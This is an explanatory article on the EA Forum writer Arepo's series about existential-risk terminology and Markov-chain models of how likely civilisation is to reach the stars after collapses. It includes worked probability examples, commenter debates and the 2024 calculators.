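# Arepo on extinction risk, lesser catastrophes and the long-run recovery of civilisation

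## October 2022: the case against the usual vocabulary of existential risk

Arepo is the pseudonym of a writer on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good. In October 2022 Arepo began a series on the forum called *Courting Virgo*, named after the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The series is about how much a catastrophe that leaves some people alive would lower the odds that their descendants ever settle the supercluster. A grant from the Long Term Future Fund, which pays for work meant to improve the distant future, gave Arepo the time to start it.

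The intended readers are longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are a leading moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, go further and hold that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. They compare humanity to an imprudent teenager, whose choice of what to study matters far more for the rest of their life than for their fun this year.

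Most longtermists have organised their work around the idea of an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord uses to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed such dangers in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), two decades before Arepo's series. Bostrom also supplied "maxipok", a rule of thumb for doing good impartially: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) recommended the rule as a strong guide to action for people with utilitarian concerns.

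Arepo suspected that in practice this had narrowed the field too far. As evidence, they looked at the latest Long Term Future Fund grant recommendations they could find in 2022. Of 45 grants, 26 went to explicitly AI-oriented projects and 6 more to projects with a large AI component, leaving 13 for everything else. Arepo did not call this a misallocation. They wrote that it would be sound if AI risk were much more tractable than the other risks, if a friendly AI would soon solve our other problems, if other civilisation-wrecking events were very unlikely, or if such an event would barely reduce humanity's chance of reaching the stars. But they thought the movement was acting as if it had already settled the matter. One fund's grants are weak evidence about a whole movement, and Arepo acknowledged that a proper survey would be a research project in itself.

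### What is wrong with the old words

Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, opened the series by criticising the vocabulary ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They thought that rules of thumb from the early days of longtermism had become part of the terms, so that people who used the terms accepted the rules without arguing for them. The post discusses a guide by the researcher Michael Aird, MichaelA (2020), *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, which Aird wrote because people kept using these terms as if they were synonyms. Arepo saw the need for such a guide as a bad sign, along with its partly overlapping circles, which give no formal relationship between the concepts.

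Arepo objected that "existential catastrophe" sounds like the end of our existence but also covers a civilisation that lasts until the end of the universe with much less welfare than it might have had. The definition doesn't specify how much less. Arepo also objected that the term combines two very different questions that deserve separate answers: how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. It even covers a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies and never spreads into space. If everyone came to believe that adding more happy people does not make the world better, and humanity stayed on Earth as a result, that would count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours the opposite view, that more good lives do make the world better, but still thought it should not be built into a definition.

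Ord had anticipated some of this. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another forum post, reproduces his answer that parents who choose not to educate their child cause no immediate suffering, yet may lock in a catastrophic outcome for the child. That is a fair defence of calling a quiet event a "catastrophe", but a weaker defence of applying the word to the happy Earthbound civilisation. The uneducated child exists and loses out, whereas the people who would have lived around other stars never exist, and the two sides of that ethical dispute disagree about whether their absence is a loss.

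Other philosophers have also found the term unclear. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) wrote that it is not completely clear what the notion means, and asked whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). MacAskill complained in a forum comment that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk, and that the term blurs the distinction between two quite different ways of affecting the future.

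The standard definitions depend most on the word "unrecoverable", which is supposed to separate an existential catastrophe from an ordinary disaster. Ord's examples include dystopias from which humanity never gets back on track. Bostrom worried about a collapse after which survivors cannot rebuild because their ancestors have burned the easily accessible coal and oil. Arepo noticed that these "permanent" states are really cases of premature extinction, because in both humanity stays stuck on Earth and dies out much earlier than it otherwise would. Nearly all the lost value comes from that early end. The misery of the intervening years is small by comparison, and so is the loss from delay, since on Bostrom's own calculation even a ten-million-year delay hardly matters.

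A tyranny that rules the whole universe until its heat death does not fit this treatment. Arepo had two replies. First, Ord himself wrote that dystopias must end eventually, so he seems not to take the case seriously. Second, if such a tyranny is a realistic possibility, it concerns how good the future is rather than whether there is one, so it belongs in a different category.

Once "unrecoverable" means "likely to end in early extinction", it comes in degrees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity now has a 50% chance of reaching the stars, and that one disaster would cut the chance to 1% and another to 10%. Someone might well call only the first unrecoverable. But if the second is twice as likely to happen, its expected loss is larger, because twice 40 percentage points is more than 49. Sorting disasters into two categories hides this, and Arepo concluded that longtermists have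 to estimate expected values whichever category a disaster falls in.

They added that nobody knows even the present odds. On some assumptions, the chance of early extinction is so high that we are already in an "unrecoverable" state, while others think one serious setback would make success very unlikely. It is also hard to imagine a real case of depleted resources or tyranny so hopeless that a strict maximiser of expected value would give up. Arepo accepted that, by the same reasoning, the 2008 financial crisis carried a little extinction risk, though this could look like a reductio.

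The argument depends on the premise that almost all the value of the future lies in settling space, which would make any future confined to Earth roughly as bad as extinction. A reader who puts great weight on the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left could reject this premise, and would see a large difference between humanity dying out next century and living here until the planet becomes uninhabitable.

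The complaint about "global catastrophe" is simpler and, I think, harder to answer than the one about "existential", so it deserves more attention than its place in the post suggests.

Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković set the usual thresholds for a global catastrophe. They considered 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage too little to qualify, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage enough. Covid-19 passed the upper threshold. By late 2022 it had caused about 6 million confirmed deaths, though the true number was probably more than 20 million, and over $10 trillion in losses. Yet Arepo was unsure whether longtermists treated it as a global catastrophe. A fixed dollar threshold also becomes a smaller share of the world economy as the economy grows. The economy was about two and a half times as large as it had been twenty years earlier, so a $10 trillion loss around 2000 would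 have done two and a half times the proportional harm.

Judging how a disaster affects the long-run future requires its magnitude, in deaths or dollars, and a separate view of its effects over the very long run. Using thresholds to make "catastrophes" the unit of concern assumes that the two are closely related. They are at the extreme, since extinction leaves humanity no future. Arepo accepted that there might be good arguments that 10 million deaths are more likely to cause long-run harm than 10,000, but objected that using this vocabulary assumes this before anyone has made those arguments.

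Here Arepo brought in maxipok, which Bostrom had called at best "a rule of thumb". Arepo thought that longtermists had come to treat it as nearly an absolute principle, and knew of no rigorous defence of it. A commenter on another forum post, *Against maxipok*, distinguished the rule of thumb, which cannot be true or false, from the claim that nearly all impartial do-gooders should be guided by it, which can. Arepo's objection can apply only to that stronger claim.

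Arepo's own aim, to raise the probability that civilisation reaches the stars, has the same form as maxipok, with "OK outcome" read as "interstellar". Arepo objects only to moving straight from that aim to a focus on the very largest disasters. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise maxipok on different grounds. They imagine a world government that would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable for ever. Under maxipok, we should choose this government, although it leaves 95% of the value in expectation, against 99% without it. Their argument concerns how good the future is, while Arepo's concerns how likely we are to get there, so one could accept either and reject the other.

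"Recovery" has at least three meanings in this literature: regaining industry, regaining something like present technology, and regaining a space programme that could settle other worlds. Arepo noted that the researcher Luisa Rodriguez moved between the first two within a single post, and that MacAskill's discussion in *What We Owe the Future* stops at the first industrial revolution. A rebuilt society might not match any earlier stage. The writer Lewis Dartnell, for example, pictures one in which old-fashioned windmills feed local electricity grids.

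None of these is what a longtermist ultimately wants. For Arepo, the question is how likely civilisation is to reach the stars, rather than "how likely is it we could reinvent the iPhone?" Getting from industry to the stars may be much harder the second time, and the new civilisation may fall too, perhaps many times over. Published estimates of recovery mostly leave out both possibilities. In *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, Arepo later defined recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. A civilisation that has recovered in this sense is still far from safe.

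### The replacement scheme

Arepo wanted terms with well-defined formal relationships, and separate categories only for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, rather than in degree, such as mountains and hills. Arepo also wanted the terms to be close to ordinary speech and to avoid suggesting ideas outside their definitions, but admitted that these two aims usually conflict.

The second post of the series set out the new terms as a tree. Each has a hopeful twin with the sign reversed (progress for regress, expansion for contraction), and the gloomy half looks like this:

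- Longtermist regress: any noteworthy fall in the expected value of the long-term future.
  - Contraction: an event that noticeably lowers the number of people we expect ever to live.
    - Milestone contraction, or milestone catastrophe: one that throws civilisation back past a key stage of development, such as industry.
    - Sub-milestone contraction: one that sets civilisation back without pushing it past such a stage.
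  - Average wellbeing decrease: an event that noticeably lowers how well we expect those people's lives to go.

Premature extinction, in this scheme, means that sentient human descendants die out significantly before the heat death of the universe.

Regress, the category at the top of the tree, is deliberately broad. Pandemics, failing states and recessions all count as regress to the extent that they change the expected value of the future. Arepo therefore saw no reason to rule out in advance that longtermists might do best by working on fairly likely, fairly minor events.

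A milestone is any recognisable achievement that seems essential on the way to astronomical numbers of people, even if it isn't good in itself. Arepo counted the development of weapons that can wreck civilisation as a milestone, because they thought it almost impossible to reach other planets without developing such weapons. Moving enough mass to found a self-sustaining colony takes far more energy than diverting an asteroid, which NASA had just done, and the ability to divert an asteroid could also be used to direct one at Earth.

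Some of Arepo's terms are cumbersome. They use "preindustrial technological milestone contraction" for the loss of most industrial technology, which MacAskill calls a civilisational catastrophe. One reader liked "milestone contraction" but found some of the other terms nit-picky. Arepo said from the start that the relationships mattered more than the words. In their later essay, they mostly write of collapse and catastrophe, and return to "existential risk" in the title.

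### Both averages rise and the total falls

A commenter found a more serious problem. Arepo had first presented expected value as the expected number of people multiplied by the expected value per person. Any regress would then have to be a contraction, a fall in average wellbeing, or both, but the commenter gave an example of a regress that is neither.

On trajectory A, the future is certain to hold 3 units of population, each with wellbeing 3, for a total value of 9. Trajectory B depends on a coin flip. Heads gives a population of 7 with wellbeing 1, and tails gives a population of 1 with wellbeing 7. The total is 7 either way, so moving from A to B loses value. But expected population on B is (7 + 1) / 2 = 4 and expected wellbeing is (1 + 7) / 2 = 4, both up from 3, so the move counts as both an expansion and an improvement in wellbeing by Arepo's definitions.

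The trouble is that the two averages multiply to 16, while the true expected total is 7. For population N and wellbeing W, the correct formula is

E[N × W] = E[N] × E[W] + Cov(N, W)

where the last term, the covariance, measures how far the two move together. On trajectory B they move in opposite directions, the covariance is −9, and 16 − 9 = 7. Arepo's original scheme holds only if the covariance is zero, as it is when population and wellbeing are independent.

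Arepo conceded the point and said that expected utility probably couldn't be split cleanly into simple factors without strong assumptions. They edited the post to move contraction and wellbeing decrease from the "core" concepts to the "heuristical" ones. In a note on the redrawn tree, they asked the reader to hold the other factor roughly equal, or no better than it would have been. The commenter agreed that the distinction was still worth having in thought experiments, but doubted its practical use unless one can argue that the correlation is weak.

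That is a real drawback, because everything Arepo built afterwards follows only the population branch. If the futures with the most people also tended to have the worst lives, measuring the loss by the fall in the chance of reaching the stars would overstate it, and the fall could even be a gain. Another commenter raised the extreme case, in which average wellbeing is below zero and fewer people is better. They also pointed out that human extinction need not mean a smaller population, since aliens or a newly evolved species might replace us. Arepo called both points reasonable but out of scope.

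A different reader asked whether the scheme builds total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, into longtermism, which is compatible with many ethical theories. Arepo had made much the same complaint about the term "existential catastrophe". They replied that "wellbeing" can be read broadly, and that replacing it with "average value" would make the scheme as general as longtermism itself. They had avoided that phrase because it sounded like a remark about the average person's values. The reply only partly answers the worry. Changing the label widens what counts as a good life, but a smaller future population still counts as regress in the tree, and someone who sees no loss in people never existing would not class it that way.

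Under Arepo's first post, a commenter called Fai also objected to the word "people", asking why longtermists speak of "humanity" and "future people" when they could say "all sentient beings". Another commenter, Pablo, quoted Ord's explanation that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that his focus on them does not exclude the interests of animals. Fai replied that readers who miss the caveat will think of humans, and so will some who have read it. Pablo then conceded that "future people" could mislead in that way. Arepo defended "people" on the grounds that it is easier to write, that philosophers have long used "person" for more than *Homo sapiens*, and that few philosophical longtermists would leave animals out. Fai answered that people had once defended "mankind" as the easier word too. A footnote in the second post gives "value-generating entities"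 as the strict meaning of "people". Fai's argument is stronger by Arepo's own test, that a term should not evoke what its definition leaves out, but "value-generating entities" would be just as poor a choice because it is so far from ordinary speech.

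## Late 2022: three models of collapse and recovery

Within days of the posts on vocabulary, Arepo published *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* (2022), which presents three models of how civilisation might collapse and recover on the way to becoming interstellar. The post gives hardly any probabilities. Arepo wanted criticism of the models' structure first, and planned to add estimates and a public calculator later.

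### Earlier estimates of recovery

In a note to *What We Owe the Future* that Arepo quotes, MacAskill had already put the chance of recovering from a civilisational catastrophe at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and at less than 90% if we had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

Luisa Rodriguez had done the most detailed work. Her *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020) covered the first years after a collapse. Her second piece, drafted in 2019 and 2020 and posted in 2022, examined whether the survivors' descendants would ever regain industry. She deliberately assumed a bad case in which they also lose farming. That loss worried her little, because several regions took up farming independently once the climate settled after the last ice age. Industry is harder to judge because it arose only once, in eighteenth-century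 Britain, and nobody can tell from one case how lucky that was. Rodriguez guessed that if history ran again, industry would follow farming after about 10,000 years, or 90,000 on a pessimistic view. She then guessed that leftover books, machines and institutions would speed this up by a factor of 3 to 90, cutting the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years, or pessimistically 1,000 to 33,000.

To turn a waiting time into a probability of recovery, she compared it with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe humanity out. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests a yearly risk below 1 in 870,000, which gave a probability between 97% and 99.99%. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone supports only a limit of 1 in 14,000, and with that limit the same waiting times gave between 32% and 99%.

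By the time she posted the draft, Rodriguez thought it too optimistic, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder for a very long time. She didn't give a revised figure. The draft also covers only one recovery. She thought there were enough natural resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but found it much less obvious that they would last through many collapses. One commenter on the draft, who was also worried about worse values emerging from a collapse, guessed that such catastrophes would reduce humanity's long-term potential by something like 10%, which is closer to the quantity Arepo wanted.

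Lewis Dartnell, who supervised Rodriguez's work, had written in a 2015 essay, *Out of the Ashes*, that an industrial revolution without coal would be at least very difficult. He never gave a probability, and he explained in a 2022 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the essay was a thought experiment. He said that plenty of coal still lies close to the surface and that oil would be the scarcer fuel. Rodriguez also argued that accessible coal remains plentiful, citing a single American surface mine that produced about twice as much in 2018 as all of Britain did in 1850. Survivors could also smelt metal with charcoal, as some Brazilian steelmakers do, and forests would grow back over abandoned farms. But as the population recovered, it would face the kind of wood shortage that raised fuel prices in Elizabethan England.

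### The chain and its states

All three models are Markov chains. A Markov chain is a list of states together with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. These probabilities depend only on the current state. Snakes and ladders works this way, because a player's next square depends on the current square and the die, regardless of the route so far. In Arepo's models, the states are stages of civilisation.

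The states are:

- **Extinction.** Whatever kind of life you value dies out at some point before the sun's death, without having escaped.
- **Survival.** People scrabble to stay alive in the years or decades after an extreme catastrophe, before things settle down.
- **Preindustrial.** Civilisation has fallen back to the technology that preceded the first industrial revolution, either directly or through a period of survival.
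- **Industrial.** Civilisation has technology like that of the first industrial revolution, but can't yet do itself enough damage to fall back to an earlier state.
- **Time of perils.** Civilisation can make technology that could throw it back to an earlier state or do something as bad as extinction, and it does not yet have multiple self-sustaining colonies.
- **Multiplanetary.** There are at least two self-sustaining settlements. Each could go on to settle other planets if the rest disappeared, and they are far enough apart for one to escape at least some kinds of milestone catastrophe that hit the others.
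- **Interstellar.** There are self-sustaining colonies around at least two stars, or civilisation is somehow guaranteed to found them.

A civilisation that reaches extinction or the interstellar state stays there, and every path eventually ends in one of the two. Permanent stagnation and lasting tyranny therefore have no separate states.

Some of the boundaries between states are blurry. Arepo wondered whether a good enough bunker system, or even New Zealand, might count as a self-sustaining colony. An outpost on another planet that could last only a few years on its own might still repopulate Earth after a pandemic, so self-sufficiency is probably a matter of degree. The order of the states also assumes that such weapons come before colonies on other planets, which Arepo thought more than 98% likely.

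Treating the interstellar state as permanently safe is a bigger assumption. Arepo argued that few disasters could reach several star systems at once, and that a technology able to do so, such as hostile AI, would probably have caused a disaster during the hundreds or thousands of years it took civilisation to spread that far. They also argued, more pragmatically, that our choices matter mostly if the universe is not full of dangers that can destroy even interstellar civilisations, because if it is, there is much less future value to gain.

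### The cyclical model: equal odds every time

In the simplest model, the transition probabilities are the same for every civilisation, so one that has collapsed five times and regained nuclear weapons has the same prospects as one that has never collapsed.

An example shows what follows. The numbers are this reference's own, chosen for easy arithmetic. From the time of perils, suppose a civilisation has a 0.5 chance of reaching the stars without a collapse, a 0.3 chance of collapsing and a 0.2 chance of going extinct. After a collapse, it has a 0.9 chance of getting back to the time of perils. It can succeed directly, or it can collapse, return and face the same odds again, so its overall chance of success, P, satisfies

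P = 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.9 × P)

which gives P = 0.5 / (1 − 0.27) = 0.685.

Just after a collapse, the chance of an interstellar future is 0.9 × 0.685 = 0.616. Extinction now would reduce the chance by the full 0.685, while a collapse would reduce it by 0.069. The relative cost of collapse, meaning its expected loss divided by the expected loss from extinction now, is therefore 0.10. The value of an interstellar future multiplies both losses, so it cancels out.

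That 0.10 is the chance of never returning, and the other numbers don't affect it. If the chance of direct success were 0.05 instead of 0.5, with extinction correspondingly more likely, prospects would be very poor, but a collapse would still be a tenth as bad as extinction. On this model, MacAskill's 95% would make collapse about one-twentieth as bad as extinction, if we take "recovery" to mean getting all the way back to the time of perils.

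Arepo thought the cyclical model captured the core of the idea that recovery is not enough. The model does show that a recovered civilisation would still be in danger. But we are in danger for the same reasons, so the prospect of repeated collapse lowers the value of our present position and the value of the position after a collapse by the same proportion. Repeated collapse alone therefore does not make one collapse nearly as bad as extinction.

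### The decay model: worse odds each time

Arepo suspected that later civilisations would have a harder time, and the second model allows for this by adding to each state a count, k, of the milestone catastrophes so far. The transition probabilities can change with k, so the preindustrial state after one collapse is treated separately from the preindustrial state after two.

The main reason to expect decline is that each civilisation uses the resources that are easiest to get. Topsoil and woodland may recover in the quiet periods. Old vehicles and buildings leave useful materials behind, but many of these will be unrecoverable, and recycling will lose more. The decline could be smooth or come in steps. Arepo thought that the first reboot (the second civilisation) would probably have coal, and that later ones probably wouldn't have fossil fuels worth extracting. They also allowed that the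 odds might improve at first, since people who remember a collapse might be more careful with dangerous technology. If that effect were strong enough, the first few reboots could have better odds than we do.

To show how much decline matters, the example can keep the present civilisation's numbers but give every later one a 0.25 chance of direct success, a 0.4 chance of collapse and a 0.35 chance of extinction. With the same 0.9 chance of return, a later civilisation's overall chance of success is 0.25 / (1 − 0.36) = 0.39. Our overall chance is 0.5 + (0.27 × 0.39), or about 0.61. A collapse would lower it to 0.9 × 0.39 = 0.35, so the relative loss rises from 0.10 in the original example to about 0.42.

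So it is the worse odds for later civilisations that can make a collapse comparable to extinction, but they have to be much worse. For the relative cost to reach 0.9 in this example, the overall chance for a civilisation that had returned to the time of perils would have to fall to about 6%.

The rate of decline also affects what would help. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats time as the main limit on humanity's chances. Arepo contrasted this with a situation in which each attempt uses up resources that the next one needs, so humanity may run out of attempts long before it runs out of time. Speeding up recovery would then do less good than improving each attempt or making more attempts possible, for instance by saving materials that many civilisations could reuse. A nuclear war would also be considerably worse than an equally deadly pandemic, because it would destroy things that several later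 civilisations might have used.

If the odds hardly decline, we might have hundreds of attempts, each with a small chance of success. Arepo pointed out that mild but very long-lasting harms, such as accumulating diseases or toxic metals, could then add up. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of extinction, and otherwise ends in a collapse from which people return. The overall chance of success is 50%. If lasting pollution cuts the chance of success per attempt to 0.7% and makes collapse more likely, with the extinction risk unchanged, the overall chance falls to about 41%. Arepo was very unsure whether any of the harms they listed would last that long.

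### Phosphorus, scrap metal and old windmills

Phosphorus is the resource Arepo tried hardest to quantify. Plants and people need it to live, and modern farming washes much of it into lakes and the sea. From an earlier discussion, Arepo took a very rough estimate of 260 to 1,390 years' supply at present rates of use. If each civilisation spent 100 to 200 years in its time of perils and used phosphorus as fast as we do, the supply would be enough for perhaps 2 to 14 civilisations.

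The bottom of that range is slightly high, since 260 years of supply divided by 200 years of use is only 1.3. In the body of the post, Arepo wrote that reserves would likely run out around the second or third reboot, which is near the pessimistic end of their range. Arepo also gave reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Later civilisations might use less each year but take longer, and even the second might struggle to mine the low-grade ore we would leave behind. Rodriguez expected no serious phosphorus limit on farming for several centuries, which is compatible with Arepo's view because a supply that lasts one civilisation for centuries may not last five.

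A commenter called Charlie asked whether decline was the normal state of things. Charlie argued that people invent renewable resources as well as using up non-renewable ones, and that if we left enough working energy technology around the world, the next civilisation might have more energy available than we started with. Charlie had listened to the Dartnell interview, in which Dartnell doubted a "green reboot" because making solar panels takes silicon nearly as pure as that in computer chips, so a society would first need plenty of energy and advanced industry. Charlie objected that survivors could use existing panels.

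Arepo replied that windmills, solar panels and reactors need constant maintenance, and that most would stop working at a useful level within a couple of generations, though the knowledge of how to rebuild them could last. Arepo agreed that better technology might keep stretching our resources if we start from where we are now, with energy to spare for research, but a poorer society would need most of its people on farms and have few left to invent. New kinds of fertiliser wouldn't solve the phosphorus problem either, because phosphorus is an element and living things need it.

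I think Arepo is right about the machines, but this doesn't settle how useful the leftovers would be. Rodriguez describes a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Survivors could build something similar with fairly simple skills. But by her figures, the average American's way of life uses about 90,000 kilowatt-hours a year, nearly twice what that windmill produced. Dartnell also stresses that steel and concrete need intense heat, which is harder to get from renewable sources than electricity is. Old technology could get a society started quite easily but still leave it far short of a space programme.

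Charlie also suggested that manufacturers could design energy equipment for durability rather than efficiency. This might be a cheap way to slow the decline, but Charlie admitted that the subject was beyond their expertise and gave no figures for how long such equipment would last.

There is a similar disagreement about metal. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that people could still smelt the remains of a skyscraper after 1,000 years, since even badly corroded metal is a rich ore. In *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, Arepo wrote that much of our metal may corrode into thinly spread particles within about 500 years. Arepo found little data on this, and the book passage they cite for the 500-year figure describes aluminium parts and stainless steel pans still lying among the trees after five centuries.

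Their argument about recycling is better. If each round of recycling loses 5% of the metal, about half is gone after 13 rounds, which takes only 130 years if a society recycles its metal every decade. Scrap might therefore greatly help the second civilisation but barely help the fourth.

### The perils-focused model: progress year by year

The third model divides the time of perils into years of progress. Each state now has two labels, k for the number of past collapses and p for the years of uninterrupted progress since the civilisation entered the time of perils. The yearly risk can change as technology and society develop, and a lesser disaster can undo a few years of progress without causing a collapse. Arepo suggested that the 2008 financial crisis might have set civilisation back a couple of years.

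Setbacks of this kind matter because they leave civilisation in danger for longer. Arepo's toy calculation assumes that the risk of a milestone catastrophe is 0.2% a year and that an economic depression sets the world back ten years. Ten more years at that risk reduce the chance of becoming multiplanetary before any such catastrophe by about 2%. If a catastrophe would reduce our long-run prospects by 20%, the depression reduces the expected value of the long-run future by 20% of 2%, or about 0.4%.

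On these figures, extinction is 250 times as bad as the depression. Arepo argued that depressions might be so much more likely, or so much easier to prevent, that they still deserve attention. Arepo offered the numbers only as a rough indication. The calculation also assumes that the ten repeated years are as dangerous as ordinary ones. A depression might make them more dangerous by raising the risk of war, or less dangerous by slowing work on new weapons.

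Counting years of progress reveals a loss from collapse that the simpler models miss. A civilisation partway through the time of perils has already survived some of the danger, and a collapse would send it back to the start. If the years we have survived have raised our chance of direct success in the equal-odds example from 0.5 to 0.6, with collapse at 0.24 and extinction at 0.16, our overall chance of success is about 0.75. The chance after a collapse is still 0.616, so the relative loss is about 0.18 instead of 0.10, even though no later civilisation is worse off than ours was when it entered the time of perils.

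Arepo proposed dividing the multiplanetary state in the same way, by the number of settled planets, but thought this division less important. They expected civilisation to be about as safe as it would ever be by the time it had three to five colonies. Of the three models, they thought the decay model might best balance realism and computing time. Three years later, they conceded that the series had probably made things too complicated.

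### What the models leave out

Arepo listed ten limitations, roughly in order of importance, starting with the focus on technological progress. A lasting world dictatorship, or unusually good or bad luck with AI safety, could change the risks in ways that have little to do with how advanced a civilisation is.

The models also don't cover whether the people who rebuild would be kinder or crueller than we are, or how well their descendants would live. Arepo called this a really important question but largely separate from the one the models address, and thought any link between the two would be very hard to model. The relative cost therefore leaves out the harm a collapse could do by making the civilisation that eventually reached the stars a worse one, which could be enormous even if the collapse barely lowered the chance of getting there.

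In the chains, a civilisation's past also affects its prospects only through the number of past collapses and the years of progress. A society that has just fallen back to industrial technology might still be able to launch its old nuclear missiles, while one that has climbed to the same level over many generations could not, yet both are in the same state. Similarly, an earlier civilisation that spent 500 years in its time of perils would have used up far more resources than one that spent 100, but each counts as one collapse.

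The time between collapse and recovery also matters. Arepo thought that a civilisation arising after 10,000 years might be better off than one arising after 500, because excess carbon dioxide would have left the atmosphere, forests would have grown back and most orbital debris would have burned up. But a longer gap would also leave less usable scrap and fewer readable books. The models don't include how long a civilisation spends in ruins, so they can't be used to compare these effects.

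The models also contain little detail about AI, partly by choice. Many people in the EA movement had studied AI risk more closely than other milestone catastrophes, and Arepo expected them to have better estimates to put in. Arepo also wanted the models to work for someone who thinks AI will be much harder to build, or will change much less, than people in the movement usually assume.

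## 2024: two calculators and what they gave

Arepo spent over a year turning the models into code. In 2024 they released a simple browser calculator and a full one in Python, with a forum post on how to use them. Users enter their own guesses at the transition probabilities, and the calculators work out the chance that civilisation eventually becomes interstellar, both from its present state and after a collapse. Arepo claimed no specialist knowledge of what the inputs should be and asked readers to send in their own estimates.

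### What an extinction-only funder assumes

Arepo wanted to make longtermists state the numbers they were already relying on. A funder who cares about the far future and spends its whole budget on preventing extinction is assuming that a dollar would do less good against any lesser catastrophe. More precisely, it assumes that the reduction in a lesser catastrophe's probability per dollar, multiplied by the share of our long-run prospects that the catastrophe would destroy, is always smaller than the reduction in the probability of extinction per dollar. Someone who chooses a career purely to prevent extinction is making the same assumption.

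Arepo linked this attitude to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater than that between peace and 99%. Arepo used the name "Parfitian fanaticism" for the outlook of maximising only the chance of avoiding near-term extinction. They disagree with it but meant the name as a description rather than an insult.

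Arepo had the impression that many longtermists, quite possibly most, hold this view, but admitted that the evidence was anecdotal. Funders such as Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge put extinction and smaller catastrophes in the same "global catastrophic risk" budget. Arepo couldn't tell whether these funders paid for work on the smaller catastrophes for the sake of the far future or for other reasons.

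Parfit's comparison is much weaker than the extinction-only policy Arepo named after him. If the harm from extinction is 1 and the harm from the 99% war is r, Parfit's claim is that 1 − r is much greater than r, which puts r well below a half. A value of 0.2 would fit that claim, yet preventing the 99% war would still be the better buy if it cost less than a fifth as much as preventing extinction. Someone could therefore agree with Parfit about how bad the outcomes are and still spend most of their money on lesser catastrophes. The extinction-only policy makes sense only if r is tiny or lesser catastrophes are hardly any easier to avert than extinction.

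### From probabilities to costs

To put a number on r, Arepo assumed that becoming interstellar would bring an astronomically large value, V, and that everything else is negligible beside it. If P(S) is the chance of becoming interstellar from state S, then

value of S = V × P(S)

Extinction now would cost V × P(now), which is everything we can currently expect. A fall to state S costs V × (P(now) − P(S)), so

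relative cost = (P(now) − P(S)) / P(now)

V cancels out, so the user never has to estimate it. Good events have negative costs on this scale. An event with a relative cost of −0.1 is worth as much as removing a 10% chance of extinction.

The calculators treat V as constant, so like the models they leave out any change in how good the eventual interstellar civilisation would be. Arepo defended this only by saying that they could see no predictable pattern in how values would change from one civilisation to the next.

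David Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters. An early version of his analysis of nuclear war modelled recovery from collapse explicitly. He told Arepo that he later switched to estimating the loss of long-run value directly, because a war could also do lasting harm by making global totalitarianism more likely or by leading to AI with worse values. The calculators count either effect only if it lowers the chance of becoming interstellar.

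### The simple calculator

The browser version modifies the cyclical model. Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, had dropped the "survival" state because Rodriguez's work suggested that people would almost certainly get through it. The same update split the time of perils into the present one, to which we can never return, and all future ones. Users can therefore give later civilisations worse odds without using the full decay model.

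For their own example, Arepo entered these chances of moving to each state next:

| Next state | From the present time of perils | From a future time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Preindustrial | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Industrial | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Future time of perils, after a lesser setback | 0.21 | – |
| Multiplanetary | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Interstellar | 0.05 | 0.01 |

They also gave a preindustrial society a 0.85 chance of regaining industry, and an industrial one a 0.98 chance of reaching a new time of perils.

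With these inputs, the chance of becoming interstellar is 0.52 now and 0.23 from a preindustrial state. Falling to that state would lose 0.29V, which is 0.29 / 0.52, or 0.56, of the loss from extinction. By this estimate, losing industry would be more than half as bad as extinction. If a war that killed 99% of people had that effect, it would be worse than Parfit's ranking allows.

Most of the loss comes from the lower chance of success in a future time of perils, which is only 0.28. Even if the survivors were certain to regain everything we have, 0.24V of the 0.29V would be lost. The other 0.05V comes from the risk that they die out before recovering. If future times of perils had the same transition probabilities as the present one, the relative cost would drop from 0.56 to about 0.17, which is the chance of never recovering (1 − 0.85 × 0.98).

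So the result depends mainly on the assumption that a later civilisation would have a 0.13 chance of settling other planets, compared with 0.46 for ours. Arepo based the inputs loosely on forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. In March 2024 its users gave a 2% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 70% chance of a sustainable settlement off Earth by then. They also gave a 69% chance that the population would pass a billion again by 3000 if it fell below 400 million this century. None of the forecasts Arepo listed was about how a second civilisation would fare once it had dangerous technology again, so the most important input was Arepo's own guess.

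Other people's guesses were very different. Five people shared their inputs, and solving the chain for each set gives relative losses from a fall to preindustrial life of 0.02, 0.16, 0.19, 0.59 and 0.96. The lowest figure comes from Vasco Grilo, a forum writer who entered a 1% chance of extinction at each stage and no chance of falling from a time of perils to industrial or preindustrial life.

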